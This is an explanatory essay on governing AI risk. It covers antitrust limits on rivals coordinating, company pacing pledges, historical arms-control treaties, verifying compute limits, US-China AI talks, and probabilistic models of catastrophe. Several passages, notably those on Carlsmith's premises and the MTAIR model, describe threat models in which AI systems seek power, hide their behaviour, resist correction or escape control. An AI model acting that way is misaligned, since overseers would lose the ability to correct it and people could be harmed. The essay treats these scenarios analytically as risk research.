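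Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Rivals can also agree to hold back protective technology, as in 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

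The Justice Department will tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. It relaunched this service in July 2026, but in August it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*), so these assurances don't necessarily last. They also don't bind private plaintiffs. A lawsuit filed in the third quarter of 2026 already accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

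Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at defined danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. This would solve the legal problem by returning the decision to governments, so it offers limited reassurance to anyone who doubts that Congress will act.

### What the companies had done by December

By the end of November, evaluators had started work inside Anthropic, so the company had begun to carry out its one unconditional commitment. OpenAI's matching pledge is harder to assess, because its work with METR and Redwood Research shows that it gives outsiders some access but not that it has the permanent evaluators Altman promised.

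The joint limits on progress were still a proposal, so developers broke no agreement by releasing new models. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation to govern the pace of AI, and repeated that stopping development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. The other leading developers had not verifiably slowed down, which was the condition of Anthropic's June offer. OpenAI released a new model on 17 November. Google released one the next day, its fourth since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile news article.

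Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company delayed its next model by six weeks and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

He hopes that rivals will copy such steps without any agreement, which he calls a race to the top. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. Copying without an agreement avoids the antitrust problem and may explain part of OpenAI's quick pledge on evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this works well only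 if Anthropic stays near the front, which also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new, more advanced model for research on the next one, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more a company might do if its rivals were bound too.

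## Whether states can agree to restrain a technology

A law that bound every American AI company would leave Chinese companies free to carry on, so the last of Amodei's three steps was an agreement between governments. Some people think such an agreement is hopeless because states never give up a powerful technology, while others reply that states have done so several times. Both sides can cite the same few treaties, partly because they disagree about what counts as giving up a technology.

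### What counts as restraint

Restraint, in the strict sense, means that a state forgoes something it could build and would gain from. Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons is a good example. By the 1960s it had reactors and a secret bomb project, its generals wanted the weapon, and the Soviet Union lay across the Baltic. Sweden still abandoned the project and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

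A country without nuclear engineers gives up nothing by promising not to build nuclear weapons. A state also shows no restraint by dropping a technology that works badly or costs more than it is worth. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, when the aircraft already looked likely to lose money. That decision is weak evidence of whether the United States would give up a profitable technology.

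To judge whether a state would have gained from a technology, we can ask whether, without an agreement, it would have been better off having it. Such a state may still benefit from a treaty, because the treaty also restrains its rivals. It is often hard to tell whether a state would have gained, because a government that gives up a useless weapon will usually present this as a sacrifice.

### Five attempts at restraint

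| Attempt | What the parties were to give up | How they could check one another | Who cheated | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic weapons and national control of the plants that make them | An international owner and inspectors | Nobody, because it never took effect | Nothing, but an arms race followed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons, for all but five members | Inspectors who account for nuclear material | Iraq, Libya and North Korea, among others | A deterrent that some members wanted |
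| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ and toxin weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union, on a huge scale | Little for the United States |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Reported figures and air samples | Smugglers and some Chinese factories | New chemicals and equipment |
| Asilomar moratorium, 1974–75 | Certain experiments with recombinant DNA | Scientists' knowledge of each other's work | Nobody, as far as we know | About seven months of those experiments |

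In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to admit inspectors and stop their own programme while the Americans still had the bomb, while the Soviet proposal required the Americans to disarm before they could check anything. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, so he might have rejected any version. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

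The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by letting the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them, in return for a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. Nearly every other state promised not to build any. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American alliances helped keep the number down by giving countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and so did American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan.

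Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s because they visited only the sites that Iraq declared. They did better in North Korea, where chemical analysis in 1992 suggested that the government had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. But detection didn't stop North Korea from announcing in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or from testing a nuclear bomb three years later.

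The United States gave up less than it might seem by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, after advisers told him the weapons were unreliable and added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the real cause until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who defected, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so the United States had no good way to prove them wrong.

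The Montreal Protocol worked best. Members agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were thinning the ozone layer, and later to stop using them entirely. They restricted trade with countries that stayed out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. When some factories in eastern China secretly made a banned CFC after 2012, scientists noticed the gas in the air and traced much of it to the region. Emissions then fell again.

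However, it made sense for the United States to cut CFCs on its own, so it hardly showed restraint in the strict sense. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an official American estimate that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, even if no other country took part. Poorer countries had less to gain and, without the fund, might well have kept using CFCs.

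The Asilomar moratorium was an agreement among scientists, not states. The scientists knew most of the people who could do these experiments, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results. Their safety rules were harder to keep. In 1977, a team in San Francisco trying to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet approved. Meanwhile, the scientists' caution did not extend to the people who most needed it, those in the secret Soviet programme that was starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

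### Why the record supports both sides

Three of the five attempts succeeded in the sense that most of the parties held back: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and Asilomar. The Biological Weapons Convention might count as a fourth, since most of its members seem to have obeyed it. But none of the five got a great power to give up a weapon that it could build and badly wanted. Baruch's plan failed, the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted the great powers that had the bomb, and the Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, the only one of the treaties that required it to give up a weapon it valued.

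The stricter question fits AI better if the leading states see AI as the key to military power. But it leaves very few attempts to learn from, and adding other treaties changes the answer. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. They destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and each sent inspectors to the other's bases. This was real restraint between rivals, but it ended when the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

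People also disagree about whether AI is more like CFCs or nuclear weapons. A state that secretly kept using CFCs gained a little money, but one that kept nuclear weapons in secret while its rivals disarmed could have dominated them. CFCs also had substitutes that were nearly as good, and they left detectable traces in the air. People who expect AI to give its owner a decisive advantage, with no safer substitute, will find the comparison with nuclear weapons more convincing.

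States, like companies, have selfish reasons to hold back if winning the AI race would probably be fatal. If AI is that dangerous, restraining it is like cutting CFCs, which the United States had good reason to do even if no other country did.

Near misses can also support either view. Iraq never got a nuclear bomb, which looks like a success for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But inspectors discovered the full extent of its programme only after Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the 1991 war. Without the invasion, it might have built a bomb within a few years. Governments did learn from this failure, and gave inspectors wider powers to visit places that a state had not declared.

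Luck also played a part in the ozone case. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen observed that industry could have chosen bromine compounds, which destroy ozone far more effectively, instead of chlorine ones. He thought the result would have been an ozone hole over the whole planet by the 1970s, before anyone understood the problem. The Montreal Protocol is therefore probably weaker evidence that states respond in time than it first appears.

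### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's villages

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave a general reason for pessimism in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined herders sharing an open pasture. Each herder, like Alexander's fish farmers, bears only a small part of the damage he does, so they all keep adding cows until the grass is gone. Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as a tax or a law. That remedy is not available between great powers, since nobody can force the United States or China to obey.

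Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many communities had avoided the tragedy of the commons without an outside ruler. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule written down in 1517 barred families from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Fishermen at Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and then moved to the next spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. They didn't need to hire guards, because the fisherman assigned to a spot would find any intruder there.

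Ostrom identified eight conditions that lasting arrangements tended to share. Great powers could meet some of them quite easily:

- The people who live under the rules help to write them, as the United States and China would.
- Outside authorities accept the group's right to make its own rules, and no higher authority could stop these two states.
- Large arrangements have smaller ones inside them. National regulators could supervise companies under a treaty.
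- Everyone knows who may use the resource. Only a few states can train the most capable models at present, though this could change.

Sharing burdens fairly, another of her conditions, would be harder. If the United States is ahead, an equal limit on both states would keep it ahead, and China could object as the Soviet Union did in 1946. It would be equally hard to persuade Washington to accept a limit that let China catch up first.

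The remaining conditions mostly don't hold between states. Great powers hide their most important military work, so they are harder to monitor than Ostrom's villagers, who could count one another's cows. The villagers also had easy ways to settle quarrels. States can take a dispute to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

The communities Elinor Ostrom studied punished a first offence lightly and repeated ones more severely. Great powers can impose tariffs on each other, but the United States and China already do this over ordinary trade, and much stronger penalties risk war. Light punishment also works only if the community can survive the first offence, such as one extra cow on a shared pasture. A single secret training run might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

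Optimists can point out that the 1987 missile treaty also met few of these conditions. It had no court and no fines, but each side knew that if it was caught cheating, the other would rebuild its missiles. That threat can be penalty enough when inspections are good and nobody can gain a decisive advantage in a single move. This is another example of the assurance game, in which inspectors provide much of the trust.

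### What inspectors of an AI agreement would need

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Inspectors would have to know where the advanced chips were, find any undeclared data centres, and work out what the chips were doing.

Chips are probably the easiest part of an agreement to verify. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the factory and track its owners. They could then check a random sample rather than every chip. If a state had secretly moved 1% of its registered chips, a check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^300). But sampling can't find chips that were never registered, including those sold before the agreement. China is also building its own chip industry, so its factories would have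 to admit inspectors too.

Large data centres are hard to hide. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips might draw around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images, news reports and social media posts to find undeclared sites, and then inspecting suspicious buildings. It also recommends borrowing a method from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a plant's design with the finished building. In a data centre, the same comparison could rule out hidden rooms full of chips.

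Finding out what the chips are doing is the hardest part. Chips training a forbidden model can look much like chips answering customers' questions, and neither state would want foreign inspectors to see its models or its military work. Engineers might solve this with security features inside the chips, or with separate devices that monitor them and reveal only whether the owner is following the rules. Much of this technology still needs to be built and tested against people trying to defeat it.

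Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise concluded that many of the ideal verification methods were not yet feasible, but they were hopeful because physical inspections can often replace the missing technology. An inspector who can walk into a data centre and question its staff has less need for a perfect monitoring chip. Verification then depends more on politics and less on engineering, because the two states would have to give each other a degree of access that Stalin refused in 1946 and Gorbachev accepted in 1987.

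Verification becomes much harder if developers can spread training over many small sites. A cluster of 100,000 chips could be split among 100 buildings that draw 1.4 megawatts each, which would hardly stand out in satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that this makes hidden clusters harder to find, but argues that tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers could still work.

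Better training methods are another difficulty. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a dangerous model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would cover machines that universities and ordinary companies use. Inspectors also can't recover a finished model once someone has copied it, since the copy fits on a few hard drives.

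An agreement to limit the largest training runs seems feasible within a few years if both governments want one and accept inspections. Nobody has a convincing way to enforce limits on small training runs or on research into better methods. Limiting the largest runs may be enough for someone who expects danger only from the most expensive models. Someone who expects cheap models to become dangerous soon afterwards will think such an agreement would delay the danger by only a few years.

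### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI risk in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that direct talks on AI safety then stopped until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced after the visit that the leaders had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI.

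The first session of the US-China AI dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in New York and Washington from the 20th to the 23rd. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue. Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

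After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on AI, a second session of it, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical. However, the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "by November", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November".

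According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term for the technology. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". The difference is minor, but it shows how easily the two governments can describe the same conversation differently.

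The US and China disagree more seriously about what the talks are for. A Chinese spokesman presented them as a step towards global governance centred on the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent has suggested narrower topics, such as AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

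The incident channel is still mostly an idea. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. It is also unclear how serious an incident must be to require a warning. If the rule covered any AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer, either country might have to report its own companies' accidents to a rival several times a year.

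A channel is also of little use if one side refuses to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, modelled on the talks that the two countries' armed forces hold to prevent accidents at sea. They argue that such talks can last if both sides find them useful. The maritime talks began in 1998, but China cancelled them in 2022 in protest at an American politician's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

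Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the new agreement. China's account said AI should remain under human control but mentioned no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has explained how it would check the other, or whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

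KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump, after months of rejecting guardrails on AI, announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

It is unclear whether the second session of the dialogue took place on time. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, so the White House could say that an exchange had occurred by November. The session between Bessent's and He's teams was separate, and according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have published its results.

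So far, neither the United States nor China has given up anything it could build and would gain from. A ban on AI acting alone in battle could be real restraint, because machines may react faster than people, but only if both governments put it in writing and found a way to verify compliance. The United States still restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Bessent says cooperation won't end the competition.

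Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so disputes unrelated to AI could disrupt it. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that Washington already accuses Beijing of breaking its promise on rare earth supplies.

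## How the assumptions can be mapped and positions compared

The likelihood of a catastrophe depends on how the assumptions discussed so far combine, so someone could have a firm view on each one and still be unable to estimate it. For example, careful companies and quick governments can partly substitute for each other, because the risk is lower if companies rarely make serious mistakes or if governments catch them.

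A list of cruxes doesn't show how much the answers should change someone's estimate of the danger. Mowshowitz's *Crux List*, for example, includes questions about whether major governments would support shutting down an AI that had escaped control, how much economic damage people would accept to do it, and how long they would switch off the internet. Researchers have tried to make it easier to get from such answers to an estimate with diagrams, models that take probabilities as inputs, and arguments that multiply the probabilities of several premises.

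### Boxes and arrows

*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) includes a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. Some boxes contain disputed hypotheses, phrased as questions, and others contain arguments, possible disasters or approaches to safety. Some arrows are labelled "Yes", "No" or "Defer". "Defer" is for people who think nobody understands a question well enough to answer it yet. Some researchers took this view of whether the first AGI would behave like an agent.

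An arrow means that one belief is evidence for another or has some looser connection with it, not that it logically implies it. For example, a sudden jump in AI ability would leave people less opportunity to correct mistakes, so someone who expects a jump has a reason to doubt the approach called "Use feedback loops to correct course as we go", though they may still favour it for other reasons. Someone who thinks a catastrophic failure would be almost impossible to recognise in advance has a reason to want something close to proof that a system is safe. Two people who disagree about the right approach can trace the arrows back until they find a question they answer differently.

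The diagram doesn't show how much that question matters, because its arrows don't indicate strength. Two people could agree about every arrow while one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 50%.

Such a map can also leave out assumptions about people without anyone noticing. Cottier and Shah omitted premises they considered important but uncontroversial among AI safety researchers. One was that people will deploy AI in settings where mistakes could be catastrophic, which is partly a claim about human conduct. They also omitted connections that seemed too weak to justify the clutter. In 2021, a reader who had begun using the diagram to analyse technology companies noticed that it had no arrow from "comprehensive AI services", a future with many specialised AI tools, to the approach of correcting course, although better tools would surely help people do that.

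The hypothesis Aird thought was missing from the map, that AI researchers will be cautious, sensible and competent, would need at least two arrows. One would lead to correcting course, as he suggested, and another to whether developers will build agents at all. Cottier and Shah noted that an agent might be more efficient than a collection of tools but too risky to build, and only a cautious developer would give up the efficiency for that reason.

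### Maps that take probabilities

In 2021 a group led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander set out to extend the diagram and turn it into a probabilistic model. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers how people might build advanced AI, how fast it might improve, whether it might develop its own goals, and how this could lead to disaster.

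In this model, an arrow from A to B means that information about A changes the probability of B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 30% chance of improving very fast. If it does, people have a 20% chance of correcting a dangerous fault in time, and if it doesn't, they have an 80% chance. The overall chance of correcting the fault in time is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 62%. With dozens of connected variables, this calculation is too complicated to do by hand, so software can pick random values for all of them many times and count how often each outcome occurs.

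The researchers planned to ask experts for the probabilities and let users substitute their own. This was mostly a plan in 2021, and the 2022 report describes a first software version that can take such estimates. The project is therefore more useful for seeing what people disagree about than for learning how large the risk is.

The MTAIR model includes human conduct in several places, but with little detail. Its "Correct course as we go" section covers whether people can fix a misbehaving AI after it appears. That depends on whether the system accepts correction, whether it hides its behaviour or seeks influence, and how fast AI is improving. None of these factors covers whether developers will look for the fault or be willing to withdraw a profitable product. The model would therefore give a diligent company and a reckless one the same chance of success if they had the same system.

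Another part covers "governing systems", which include governments, laws, institutions, norms and even other AI systems. The model includes them because they might stop the leading AI project from gaining enough power to dominate everyone else. This one part would have to cover whether a legislature acts in time, whether a regulator has suitable powers and whether rival states cooperate.

The model also allows for a race to build advanced AI, economic pressure to take people out of decisions, and the chance that those who run the leading project want something terrible. In one outcome, named after Alexander's Moloch, competition destroys most of what people value even though the technology works as intended. But the researchers worked out what might happen inside an AI in much more detail than how a company decides whether to release one. They also admitted leaving out the possibility that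 people recover after temporarily losing control, which matters a great deal to anyone who expects humanity to respond well in a crisis.

### Letting language models draw the map

Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to save researchers the weeks it takes to build a model of AI risk. His system, AMTAIR, uses language models to extract the claims in a text, arrange them by what depends on what, and add probabilities. The result is a Bayesian network, in which each variable has a separate probability for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. For example, a government's response could have one probability if companies report their accidents and another if they hide them.

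Meyer reports that the system took minutes to extract complex models, including one of a well-known argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He calls the extraction imperfect and his validation preliminary. Automation also can't fill gaps in the original argument, so a faithful map of a text with little about governments will contain little about them.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to map what guests said about AI in interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Their method sorts premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and value judgements, and adds premises that speakers seem to rely on without stating them. To compare two speakers, it identifies claims that can't both be true, then separates disagreements that would disappear if another were settled from root disagreements, which would remain. This is close to the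 test for a crux, except that it applies to what people said in public, which may not be what would change their minds.

One comparison is between Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Some of LeCun's premises are about people. He says that breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will keep a decisive lead, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance to find a countermeasure.

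Koçak and colleagues list three root disagreements between the two men: whether AI abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many good AIs could make a failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to irreversible failures. More examples of people handling ordinary accidents well would therefore do little to persuade Yampolskiy.

### Carlsmith's six premises

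In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, took a simpler approach. He set out one argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 and gave each premise a probability, assuming that all the premises before it are true. The argument is about AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy.

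| Premise | Probability | How human conduct affects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Very little, in Carlsmith's account |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | People decide which tasks they want AI to do |
| 3. Systems that would seek power are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | Decision-makers may misjudge a risk or accept it |
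| 4. Some systems seek power after deployment and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People may respond badly to earlier failures |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may fail to contain it |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | None, since this is a judgement of value |

Multiplying the six gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. In May 2022 he said that his estimate had risen above 10%.

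Premises 4 and 5 depend most on how people behave. Carlsmith worries that companies will release AI that is too useful to resist. He doesn't expect them to release AI that obviously misbehaves, since nobody would find it useful. He compares the useful kind to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. In a pandemic, people would be under great pressure to use the chimpanzees, even if they knew the animals might seize power given the chance.

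He thinks many people would use such a system responsibly. But more people will become able to build one over time, and some will be overconfident or care more about profit. He is also pessimistic about international coordination, partly because of the response to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to form a consensus by the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

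Carlsmith also expects people to see many early failures, and thinks frightening ones might lead to product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans that would otherwise be unthinkable. He notes that accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. For these reasons, he gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false and premise 5 a 60% chance, in each case assuming the earlier premises are true.

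If someone accepted Carlsmith's other figures but put both of these premises at 20%, the estimated risk would be 0.8%. With both at 90%, it would be 16%. Two people could therefore agree about how hard it is to make AI safe and still give risk estimates that differ twentyfold.

### A smaller model, with invented numbers

Premises 4 and 5 each combine several kinds of human conduct, which a simpler model can help separate. The numbers here are invented. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both think there is a 30% chance that an advanced AI system will have a dangerous flaw. They agree that the system will cause a catastrophe only if the developer fails to deal with the flaw and nobody outside the company stops the system.

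The optimist thinks the developer has a 90% chance of noticing the flaw and, if it does, a 90% chance of fixing it properly. The developer therefore succeeds 81% of the time and fails 19%. The optimist gives the outside response a 10% chance of failing, so the risk is 0.3 × 0.19 × 0.1, or about 0.6%.

The pessimist thinks the developer has a 50% chance of noticing the flaw and a 40% chance of then fixing it, so the developer has an 80% chance of failing to fix it. The pessimist also gives the outside response an 80% chance of failing. The risk is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 19%.

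To find out which belief matters most, we can start with the optimist's figures and replace one part at a time.

| Figures used | Developer fails | Outside response fails | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimist's | 19% | 10% | 0.6% |
| The optimist's, with the pessimist's noticing and fixing | 80% | 10% | 2.4% |
| The optimist's, with the pessimist's outside response | 19% | 80% | 4.6% |
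| The pessimist's | 80% | 80% | 19% |

With these numbers, the outside response is the bigger crux. Changing it multiplies the optimist's risk by eight, while changing the developer's noticing and fixing multiplies it by about four. The two people would therefore do better to discuss governments than companies.

The effect of noticing flaws also depends on how likely developers are to fix them, and vice versa. If the pessimist became as confident as the optimist only about noticing, the risk would fall from 19% to about 15%, because developers would still leave most of the flaws they noticed unfixed. Becoming as confident only about fixing would reduce it to about 13%, and becoming as confident about both would reduce it to 4.6%. Evidence that monitoring has improved should therefore reassure someone much more if they also trust companies to act on what they find.

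The 30% estimate matters too, even though both people accept it. If they learned that the chance of a dangerous flaw was only 1%, the pessimist's estimate of the risk would fall to 0.64% and the optimist's to about 0.02%. The pessimist's figure would still be about 34 times the optimist's, but they might no longer think the difference worth arguing about.

### What can go wrong when people multiply

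The model treats a developer's failure and a failed outside response as unrelated, but they will often have the same cause. A company that misses a flaw can't warn the government about it, and a flaw that is hard for engineers to understand will be hard for regulators too. If the two failures overlapped as much as possible, the optimist's risk would rise from 0.6% to 3% (0.3 × 0.1), because every failed outside response would occur when the developer had also failed. The pessimist's would rise only from 19% to 24%. Overlap therefore weakens the optimist's case more, because that case relies on one safeguard working when another fails.

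The overlap could also go the other way, since a scandal at a careless company might produce a stronger government response. An analyst can allow for either possibility by asking how likely the outside response is to fail *given* that the developer has already failed. Carlsmith asks this kind of question at every step, but he warns that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and may then treat the premises as less closely related than they are.

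Long chains of premises are also a problem because people are often reluctant to put a probability above 90%, so each extra premise tends to make the conclusion look less likely. Ten premises at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". The same habit can exaggerate a risk if someone instead lists everything that must go right. If survival requires five safeguards and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance of survival is 59%.

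Nate Soares objected to Carlsmith's argument along these lines, saying it might be more natural to look for the many ways a catastrophe could happen than to describe one way with many requirements. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argued that the focus should have been on reaching a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than on avoiding one, and that Carlsmith's framing would probably make readers' estimates too low. Another reader, commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version Carlsmith posted for discussion, pointed out that a 5% risk means about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought this was far too confident.

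Carlsmith agreed that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false, so multiplying their probabilities gives a lower bound, and he said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But he argued that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only modest reassurance, because he already knew the original answer. When he tried low and high estimates for the original premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

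Another difficulty is that the human factors all depend on how fast AI improves. The optimist's figures may assume that people will have years to study each generation of AI. If they had only weeks, developers would notice fewer flaws and have less time to fix them, and governments would have almost no time to act. The optimist might then agree with the pessimist about everything. Shah himself thought disaster far more likely if AI improved suddenly. The 2019 diagram and the MTAIR model handle this better than a simple product because both connect the speed of progress with people's ability to correct course.

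It also matters whether a figure applies to one system or to all of them. If ten systems each carried the optimist's independent risk of 0.6%, the combined risk would be almost 6%. With the pessimist's 19%, it would be about 88%.

### Six positions

Few people have published a probability for every factor in a model like this one, but what people have written can still be compared question by question. The comparison below covers Shah and Amodei, discussed earlier, and four other positions.

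Paul Christiano, one of the relatively hopeful researchers whom AI Impacts interviewed in 2019, doesn't rule out a slow disaster. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), he described a world where people gradually hand decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable goals, such as higher profits or less reported crime, instead of what people really want. In *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation* (2023), he supported companies' voluntary policies but also wanted regulation.

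Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They therefore want governments to prevent anyone from building it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this picture of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the world over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They treat inventing new methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate steps, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition must make AI unsafe. They point to self-driving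 cars, where companies with serious accidents have dropped out while the more careful Waymo has expanded.

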